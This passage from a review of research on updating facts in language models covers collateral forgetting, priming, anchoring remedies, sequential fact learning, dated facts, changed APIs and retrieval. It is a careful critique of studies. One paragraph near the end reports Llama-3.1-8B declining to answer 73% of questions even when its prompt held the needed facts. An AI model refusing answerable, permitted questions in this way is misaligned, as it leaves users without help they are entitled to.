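| Qwen3.6-27B | 31,948 | 33.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40,587 | 21.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the smallest model as the most resistant to spreading errors, but in these totals the largest model lost the fewest facts. All four models showed measurable damage at every distance. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate fell from 94% at one step to 75% at five.

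### Whether the errors travel along links

The model lost a third of the tested facts after one was changed, but the training may have damaged the whole model. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 50 unrelated questions, and they write that stable performance on them would rule out general collapse. But they report no score, so the check can't support their interpretation.

Their other results suggest that much of the damage was general. They trained models on batches of 100 updates from either CounterFact or MQuAKE, then tested facts that shared no entity with any of the updates. In Qwen3.5-9B, about 90% of these facts flipped with either dataset. In Gemma, 77% flipped after the CounterFact updates but only 9% after the MQuAKE ones. These results show that a fact can be lost without a direct link to an update, but they don't settle what happened in the main experiment, because a hundred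 updates may do more harm than one.

The small decline in damage with distance supports the same conclusion. If errors spread along the links between facts, facts five steps away should be damaged much less than facts one step away. However, hubs such as the United States can connect almost any two facts in a few steps, so distance may be a poor measure of how related they are. Measuring flip rates for facts in disconnected parts of the graph, after the same single updates, would show how much of the damage depends on the links.

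The damage also varies for reasons that Zhang and colleagues don't explain. Qwen3.5-9B lost 52% of the tested facts in the main totals, but about 80% in the separate experiment, which used 30 updates. A few of the flips among facts closest to the edited one could be intended consequences of the edit, since the flip rate counts any change from the original answer as an error.

The researchers ruled out one simple explanation, that the model was confusing similar names. Pairs of entities with nearly identical names had a flip rate of 64%, but they made up less than 1% of the total. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, similarity of spelling had almost no correlation with flipping. The kind of overlap that Kaplan and colleagues describe is still possible, because a model probably represents "Lyon" and "Marseille" in similar ways even though the names have few letters in common.

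### Facts with popular answers

Zhang and colleagues measured a fact's popularity by counting how many facts in the graph have the same answer. Their main finding is that popular facts flipped more often than rare ones in all four models, whether the updated fact was itself popular or rare.

This only appears to contradict the evidence that well-known facts are harder to remove or replace, because the measure describes the popularity of the answer rather than the whole fact. For example, the fact that a village in Ohio is in the United States counts as highly popular even if few documents mention the village. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also compared their counts with how often each name appears in a sample of Wikipedia. The correlation was moderate (0.41). ESPN and Dell, for example, each had at least 15 links in the graph but appeared only once in the sampled text.

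A popular answer is also a good guess. A model that knows nothing about a company with an English name could say it is based in the United States and often be right, and FACTPROP would record the fact as known. A model rarely guesses a rare answer correctly, so when it gives a correct rare answer, it has probably stored the fact. The group with popular answers may therefore contain many more guesses, which a small change in the weights could overturn.

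Suppose stored facts flip 30% of the time and lucky guesses flip 60% of the time. If 40% of the correct answers about popular facts are guesses and none of those about rare facts are, the flip rate is 42% for popular facts and 30% for rare ones. Popular facts look more fragile, even though popularity has no effect on how often stored facts flip.

These numbers are invented, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test for guessing. They could do so by replacing the subject of each question with a made-up name of the same kind. If the model still answers "United States", its original answer may have depended little on the subject. They could also keep only facts that the model gets right across many prompts, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and compare facts whose correct answers start with the same lead over the next-best answer.

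The kind of question could also matter. Popular answers are often countries, and some of the updates changed the country a city or company belongs to. Such an update might make the model answer other questions of the same form with the new country. Zhang and colleagues suggest controlling for the relation in future work.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a small independent study, found no link between frequency and damage. Its model could initially match 43 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, to their identifiers. After fine-tuning on some of the vocabulary, the model got 24 of them wrong, and none of the frequency measures predicted which ones. The only significant predictor was whether the fine-tuning data included the term, which made it 90% less likely to be lost. With so few facts, the study could easily have missed a modest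 effect of frequency. The lack of a visible effect is still notable because each answer is a specific code, so guessing hardly ever works.

### Whether popular facts are easier to change on purpose

Zhang and colleagues also claim that a direct update is more likely to change popular knowledge. The evidence for that should be how often the model adopted the false answer. They define such a measure, which counts an update as successful if the false answer scores higher than a set of alternatives, but they report no success rates for popular or rare facts. They instead cite the flip rate after *nearby* updates, which measures accidental damage.

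The missing success rates also matter because some of the flips could be damage from training that failed to teach the new answer. The LoRA updates changed only weights in the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues found that training only those layers taught their model just 1% of the 8,000 unknown facts. Training on 150 questions about one fact is much more concentrated, though, so the updates may well have succeeded.

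Studies that did measure direct changes suggest the opposite. Ma and colleagues found that edits to popular subjects were less likely to carry over to other wordings. In RippleEdits, ROME produced 54% of the logically implied changes in GPT-J for edits to randomly chosen entities, but only 6% for edits to popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular entity has more consequences for the model to infer.

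The evidence that updating popular facts causes more damage is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that updating popular facts generally led to more flips, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. They also found that these updates changed the model's attention to immediate neighbours more than updates to rare facts did, but the pattern was inconsistent at greater distances. In the separate experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, with ten updates of each kind, the flip rate was higher for rare facts (85%) than for popular ones (81%).

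### Protecting facts during the update

Zhang and colleagues used their finding to design a remedy called PopAnchor. It adds a second term to the loss, which penalises the model for changing its answers to a small set of "anchor" questions with popular answers:

L = L_update + 0.1 Σ KL(P_original(· | x) ‖ P_updated(· | x))

The sum runs over the anchor questions x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the updated model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The anchors have no path to the facts around the update, so the method doesn't train on the test questions. The table compares 100 popular anchors with the same number of random or rare ones.

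| Updates | Model | No anchors | Random | Rare | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTPROP, single | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| CounterFact, batch of 100 | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9% | 76.4% | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| CounterFact, batch of 100 | Gemma-4-31B | 76.5% | 68.5% | 65.9% | 55.7% |
| MQuAKE, batch of 100 | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 48.3% | 69.8% | 41.4% |
| MQuAKE, batch of 100 | Gemma-4-31B | 9.3% | 35.1% | 17.5% | 6.2% |

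Popular anchors gave the lowest flip rate every time, and even five of them helped on FACTPROP. They also worked better than anchors that resembled the update questions. But most of the facts still flipped in three of the five rows, and for Qwen on MQuAKE, random anchors provided most of the benefit.

In the last row, random anchors nearly quadrupled the damage, which is odd because they should hold the model closer to its original behaviour. Each benchmark result comes from one batch of updates, so differences of a few points between methods may be noise. The researchers also don't report whether anchoring made the updates less successful. A penalty on change could reduce damage partly by preventing the model from learning the false answer.

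If many of the lost facts were guesses, anchors with popular answers would protect them by preserving the model's tendency to answer "United States". The fact that these anchors work best therefore doesn't show that well-known facts are fragile.

### Words that intrude on other answers

A flip rate counts wrong answers but doesn't show what the model said instead. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) directly tracked one kind of error, which they call priming, in which a word from the new text turns up in unrelated answers. After training on a passage that links joy to the colour vermilion, a model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

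To study priming, they built a dataset called Outlandish. It has 1,320 short texts, written mostly by a Gemini model. Each ends in one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts to scrambled words. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on each text, typically by inserting it into 20 consecutive steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and measured priming as

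S = average over test prompts x of P_after(w | x) / P_before(w | x)

where w is the keyword and the test prompts concern the same theme as the text, such as the colour of sand.

The probability the model gave the keyword in its original passage was the best predictor of priming among eight measurements taken before training. When this probability was below about one in a thousand, learning the text caused priming, and above that there was very little. The pattern appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama, and in PaLM-2 it was clear after three presentations spaced 20 steps apart. Priming was much weaker on prompts about a different theme.

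Because priming is a ratio, a keyword that starts out very rare in the test answers could score high without ever appearing in them. That can't explain the link with the keyword's probability in the passage, because all 110 texts for a keyword use the same starting model and test prompts, and so have the same denominator. Differences between their scores therefore come from what the model learned. In samples from the trained models, the keyword appeared more often when its score was higher.

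The new answer's probability before training predicts priming. If "Lyon" starts at 0.0001 after "The capital of France is", it is well below the threshold, so we would expect training on "The capital of France is Lyon" to push "Lyon" into answers about other cities. An answer can also be improbable without contradicting anything the model has learned, and many of the texts are fantastical stories of this kind. A conflicting update causes priming because its answer is improbable, so an improbable answer about an invented person should cause it too.

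Sun and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which, the "stepping-stone" method, rewrites the text so that the surprising word is easier to predict. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a claim that they are a bright red-orange, more accurately described as vermilion. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The test used the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, so their scores would probably have fallen somewhat on a second test anyway. But ordinary rewriting and added text about the claim's consequences reduced priming less, so retesting alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

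They found the other remedy by accident while checking which weight changes mattered. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both the memorization of the text and the priming. Discarding the largest 8% reduced priming in PaLM-2 by a median of 96%, without erasing the memorized text or making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. Results for Gemma and Llama were similar.

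Nobody knows why this works. Priming grew in step with memorisation in PaLM-2 but not in Gemma or Llama, so the larger change needed to learn a surprising word may not explain why it causes priming. When testing both remedies, Sun and colleagues counted a text as learned if the model could still predict the keyword in its original passage. They didn't test whether the model would give the new answer to reworded questions or defend it, so the remedies might reduce wanted generalisation as well as priming.

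### Hard to replace on purpose and easy to disturb by accident

Much of the apparent conflict between resistance and forgetting comes from how the two are scored. A fact counts as overwritten only if the model gives one particular new answer, ideally across many wordings, in reasoning and under challenge, whereas it counts as damaged if the model gives any other answer to a single question. If a model becomes confused about a fact, that fact is therefore scored as damaged but not as overwritten.

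The LoRA updates by Nguyen and colleagues show how large the difference can be. On reworded CounterFact prompts, Qwen-3-4B gave the new answer 25% of the time and the old one 10% of the time. Judged as attempts at overwriting, three-quarters of the updates failed, which makes the facts look stubborn. But if those same facts had been bystanders to some other update, the old answer's absence from 90% of replies would have made them look extremely fragile. (The true loss is smaller, since the model probably didn't know all of them beforehand.)

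Scoring is only part of the explanation. The loss pushes the model toward the new answer only until it has learned the training sentences, and unless the developer adds something like anchors, no term in the loss corrects an unrelated fact that drifts. An update can therefore damage other facts even if it fails. In the GPT-2 experiments, a model that learned only 28% of the contradictions still lost most of its unrelated facts.

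A low prior probability makes both problems worse. Slocum and colleagues found that models were less likely to adopt false claims they had initially considered improbable, and Sun and colleagues found that words with a low prior probability were more likely to appear in other answers after training. In the toy model, both effects occur because a less probable answer needs a larger change to carry over to new wordings, and a larger change also alters everything else more.

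The studies also test different facts. Research on resistance usually chooses facts that the model is supposed to know well, whereas counts of bystander facts include lucky guesses and answers that the model only slightly preferred to others. This could reconcile the conflicting results on popularity. Ma and colleagues measured the popularity of the subject and whether the model adopted a new answer, while Zhang and colleagues measured the popularity of the answer and whether the original one disappeared. A question about which country an obscure American town is in has an unpopular subject but a popular answer. Some bystander facts may not be lost, since Palit and colleagues recovered many facts that their models seemed to have forgotten.

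No study has yet tested the same facts both as targets, which training tries to replace, and as bystanders, which it should leave unchanged. A researcher could take a few hundred established facts, train one copy of a model to replace half of them and another copy to replace the other half, and test every fact in both copies with the same wordings. The researcher would record separately whether the old answer disappeared and whether a particular new one replaced it. If established facts really are both hard to replace deliberately and easy to damage accidentally, many should lose their old answer as bystanders but keep it as targets. If the contradiction comes mostly from scoring, the old answer should disappear at least as often from the targets, even where the model doesn't reliably learn the new answer.

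## Training methods that make an update hold

Some of the methods described so far help an update last or limit its side effects. Training on varied documents helps the model give the new answer to more questions, CoRSA increases the margin between the new answer and the old one, and PopAnchor protects some unrelated facts. But none of them reduces the model's confidence in the old answer before the update begins.

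### Weakening a confident wrong answer first

Xue and colleagues tried to reduce that confidence beforehand. To find the conflicts, they turned each fine-tuning example into a multiple-choice question, put it to the original model and flagged the example if

P(y | x) > T and y ≠ y_SFT

Here y is the model's answer to question x, y_SFT is the answer in the fine-tuning data, and T is a confidence threshold. The paper doesn't give a value for T, so other researchers can't reproduce the selection exactly.

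They then collected text related to the flagged examples from Wikipedia and specialist sources, mixed it with general text, continued pretraining the original model on the mixture, and repeated the fine-tuning. They had designed the procedure for facts missing from a model, and in that version the retrieved text makes up 20% of the mixture and leaves out direct content from the examples the model failed to learn.

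In tests of four Qwen and Llama 2 models on four sets of questions, the share of flagged examples fell by 2.5 to 4.0 percentage points. For Qwen 7B on science questions, for example, it fell from 12.3% to 8.8%. In every case, only about a quarter of the conflicts were removed.

Accuracy on whole benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points after fine-tuning, but the researchers don't report the gain on the flagged examples alone. Qwen 7B gained 2.8 points on science questions. If that entire gain came from flagged examples, and they were as common in the test as in the training data, the method would have corrected about 23% of them.

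Longer fine-tuning might have achieved the same result, but the researchers report testing this only for missing knowledge, not for conflicts. In that test, increasing fine-tuning from 2 to 10 passes raised accuracy by 1.0–1.4 points, while continued pretraining raised it by 7.9–8.7 points.

They also measured how often fine-tuning data conflicts with pretraining data. For each of 35,000 fine-tuning examples, they searched OLMo2's pretraining text for related passages and used a GPT model to judge whether the passages contradicted the example. They found contradictions for 14.5% of all examples and 18.4% of those about professional knowledge.

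Continued pretraining lowered OLMo2-7B's scores on all six general benchmarks, by 1.2% to 8.1%. The losses were largest where the fine-tuning data conflicted most with the pretraining text. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model was still adjusting to the new material, but ordinary forgetting would produce the same pattern, and they don't show that the scores later recovered.

The method also needs existing text that supports the new answer. Wikipedia can help correct a model's mistake about medicine, but a developer who wanted the model to say that Lyon is the capital of France would have to write the supporting documents.

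### Facts that arrive one after another

A developer who updates a model repeatedly also needs earlier updates to survive later ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each LoRA update into the weights before training on the next. Most of these facts contradicted general knowledge. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. But the model had no previous answer about Zorvathine itself, so these updates fall somewhere between adding new facts and overwriting known ones.

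The researchers compared training on the same statement repeated in two formats with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with the common knowledge it contradicts.

They also compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written answers, with distillation, which trains a "student" model to match the probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher was a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student saw the same question without the fact. In off-policy distillation, the teacher wrote the answers in advance, while in on-policy distillation, the student wrote new answers throughout training and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each token.

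After the twentieth fact, they asked new questions about the first nineteen:

| Training method | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation, varied prompts | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, varied prompts | 27–31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, varied examples | 46% |

The range for on-policy distillation covers two measures of the mismatch between student and teacher. The contrast was similar for a second set of facts, at 2.9% with repeated statements and 36.8% with varied examples.

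In another experiment, the researchers separated how the model learned a fact from how it learned the ten facts that followed. The table shows how often it still answered questions about the original fact correctly:

| Original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3) when used for the later facts, but made no clear difference when used for the original fact. A developer who trains one update on varied examples can therefore still lose it by training the next ones on repeated sentences.

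The toy model doesn't predict this, because in it several wordings disturb the answers to other questions as much as one does, but it ignores the form of the answers. Repeating one sentence may teach a language model to give that sentence whatever the question, whereas varied examples require different replies to different questions. The errors support this explanation. When the language model had learned a fact from repeated statements and could no longer answer any question about it, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact.

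The size of the updates could also explain the result. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and the researchers didn't control for this. In a separate attempt to reduce interference, they penalised each LoRA update for overlapping with earlier ones. This reduced the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required the earlier facts was only slightly higher with the penalty (46.7%) than without it (44.4%).

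The model still partly retained many of the lost facts. When it failed every question about a fact, a plain statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. These facts resemble the old ones that Palit and colleagues recovered, although O'Neill and colleagues didn't try to restore the answers.

Varied examples also helped immediately after the model learned a fact. A model trained on repeated statements of a fact often just stated it when a question required using it, and eight times as much training didn't consistently help. Training on varied recall questions and restatements removed most of this problem, even without worked examples of using the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) similarly found that a little practice with one form of request helped the model retrieve other facts it had never seen in that form.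 Developers may therefore not need to write every fact in every format.

Even with the best method, the model could answer at most half of the questions about earlier facts. After the twenty updates with varied examples, its average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions also fell from 81% to 62%.

### Facts that used to be true

Many real updates replace an answer that was correct when the model learned it. The training text could include that history, with a sentence such as "Paris was the capital until 2024, and Lyon has been since." This is consistent with older documents that give Paris as the capital, so the model might resist it less. But the model might only learn to answer Paris when a question mentions an early date and Lyon when it mentions a late one.

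Models do have some components that use dates this way. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads that help recall facts tied to a particular year. Switching these heads off made the models worse at recalling such facts, but not at recalling facts that don't change. The heads responded both to numbers, as in "In 2004", and to descriptions of a year in words.

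The toy model illustrates how this could affect an update. Suppose Paris starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 over Lyon on three questions: the capital in 2010, the capital in 2026, and the capital with no date given. Suppose each question overlaps the others by 0.8. The table shows the probability of "Lyon" after two kinds of training. The first trains on Lyon for 2026 until that answer has a probability of 99%. The second also trains on Paris for 2010, until the right answer to each dated question has a probability of 99%.

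| Question | Lyon for 2026 only | Both dated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in 2026 | 99% | 99% |
| Capital in 2010 | 86% | 1% |
| Capital, no date | 86% | 26% |

Training on the new answer alone also makes the model wrong about the past. Training on dated statements of both answers corrects this, but the model then usually gives the old answer, "Paris", when the question has no date. More training on the dated statements doesn't change that as long as the model is equally confident in both. The developer would also need to train on undated questions with the new answer, which again conflicts with the old one.

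Real models may separate dates better than this, especially if they have attention heads dedicated to dates. Researchers would need to test the same update with and without dates to find out, but recent work on changing facts has mostly addressed other problems.

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoided most conflicts with pretraining data by inventing events set between 2030 and 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a World Cup. They estimated how well established the original facts were by counting Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject and the original answer. In MQuAKE's collection of false facts, 38% of these pairs appear together on at least 1,000 pages, compared with 0.4% for the invented events. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on false versions of facts whose pairs appear together that often,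 it correctly answered only 18% of questions about related facts.

They taught models the future events by training them on invented news articles of about 1,000 words, then on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When an event changed something about an existing subject, the rejected replies could include the outdated answer, much as CoRSA's loss does. This raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points over earlier methods. The gain doesn't show that dates lower resistance, because it comes from the whole procedure and most of the events add facts without replacing any.

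*AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used start and end dates from Wikidata to find real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming UK prime minister, an office Boris Johnson had held. These real updates weren't consistently easier to learn than false ones. With LoRA, GPT-J learned 91% of the real updates and 86% of the false ones in CounterFact, but Mistral 7B learned 26% of the real ones and 91% of the false ones. The two sets contain different facts, which may explain some of the difference.

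*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the correct answer as dependent on the date and checks whether a model names the current holder of a position, a past holder or someone who never held it. If a model were trained on an update that includes dates and then asked questions that don't, this check would show whether it had replaced the old answer or only learned which date goes with which answer.

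### Software that has changed

Programmers face this problem when a library changes its API, the set of functions and arguments that other programs use. Code written for the old version stays online and in training data. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites earlier findings that programmers eventually replace only 22% of calls to outdated functions and that 37.4% of the API calls GPT-3.5 predicted were outdated.

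In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) tested whether retraining could help. They had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to functions in seven Python packages, such as a new option for sorting in reverse order. GPT-4 also wrote 670 programming problems that called for the changed functions. A solution counted only if it passed its tests with the new version of the function and failed at least one with the old version, so a model couldn't succeed by ignoring the change.

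They compared putting the documentation in the prompt with fine-tuning on either the documentation or worked examples. These are the success rates on the first attempt:

| Model | Original | Documentation in prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder v1 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder v1.5 | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

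Training on the documentation barely helped, even though the same text did help when it was in the prompt. Training on two worked examples of the change, repeated and mixed with examples of another change, helped much more. In a follow-up, the third model scored 9.6% when trained only on examples of unrelated changes and 34.8% when examples of the change being tested were included, so it was learning the change itself as well as the style of the problems.

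The training also damaged other abilities. On ordinary programming problems, the first-attempt score fell from 39.8% to 17.0% for CodeLlama and from 67.1% to 37.3% for DeepSeek Coder v1.5, but rose slightly for DeepSeek Coder v1. Many of the invented changes only added an option, so the old code remained valid and the conflict was milder than if a function had been removed or renamed. FineTuneBench tested renamed functions, and the OpenAI models rarely used the new names in code even after learning them.

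Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, studied real changes but supplied them in the prompt. They tested eleven models on 270 changes to Python libraries, taken from versions released after December 2023. Given only a short description of the change, the models at least partly adopted it in 74.6% of cases. Of the code that adopted the change, 42.6% ran, rising to 66.4% when the prompt included full documentation. With the short description, then, only about 32% of all attempts both adopted the change and ran.

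Among the answers that didn't adopt the change, 42.1% left out the required function, while only 16.4% used the old API. Many of the programs that did adopt it failed because of wrong arguments, which full documentation would help correct. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 percentage points.

Retraining and prompting can also work together. *ReCode* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model follow updated documentation in its prompt, without storing the changes in its weights. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) similarly recommends storing changeable details in external documents and using fine-tuning to improve how models apply them. In its tests, fine-tuning helped with unfamiliar APIs mainly when the prompt also contained the relevant documentation. Relying on external documents avoids retraining each time a library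 changes, but the prompt still has to include the right page.

### Supplying the new fact in the prompt instead

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on facts they didn't already know, using questions from PopQA, which is built from Wikidata. It compares a version that writes the facts into the weights with versions that use retrieval, which searches a collection of text and adds what it finds to the prompt.

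Retrieval was more accurate than knowledge in the weights when each fact was a separate sentence in the collection. The best version of retrieval answered about 99% of questions correctly with either model, while the weights alone gave 82% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger one. Combining the two methods gave 98–99%. When the search had to find facts within longer passages, retrieval was less accurate than the weights for both models. Adding retrieved passages then raised the larger model's accuracy from 90% to 92% but lowered the smaller model's, because a wrong passage could lead it to change a correct answer.

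Answering from the weights also took a shorter prompt, 75 tokens compared with between 90 and 827 for the retrieval versions. The study describes this as a tenfold reduction, but that is true only against the longest prompts. These counts also leave out the computation needed to write the facts into the weights, which shorter prompts offset only if users ask about those facts often enough.

Because those facts were new to the models, the comparison can't show which approach works better when a model has already learned an old answer. The *AKEW* experiments by Wu, Pan and colleagues did use changed facts, though with older models. When real updates were given as simple statements, Mistral 7B answered correctly 99–100% of the time with the update in the prompt, 56% after editing with MEMIT and 26% after LoRA. When the same updates were given as paragraphs from Wikipedia, accuracy was still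 73–92% with prompting but almost zero with LoRA. With GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT matched prompting on simple statements.

The twenty-fact experiment by O'Neill and colleagues allows a similar comparison within one set of updated weights. The model correctly answered 46% of questions that required using the earlier facts. When the researchers put each fact back in the prompt, it correctly answered 77% of such questions about all twenty facts, so it could still use from the prompt much of the knowledge it couldn't use from its weights.

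Prompting fails in different ways. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval answered only 17% of questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 73% of the time even when the prompt contained the relevant facts. Its training to avoid guessing about the future may have contributed to these refusals, since the events were set in the 2030s.

A model may also repeat a fact from its prompt without being able to reason from it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 premises that contradicted common knowledge, such as that heavy rain makes deserts expand. They then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether rain helps cactuses grow, that combined the premise with something the model had already learned. Both models scored close to 50%, no better than guessing, but scored at least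 90% when the premise agreed with common knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples of this kind of reasoning helped only slightly.

A developer can remove a fact from the prompt by deleting a sentence. But the tests of implanted claims showed that a user can also get the model to abandon a fact in the prompt more easily than one it learned from documents.
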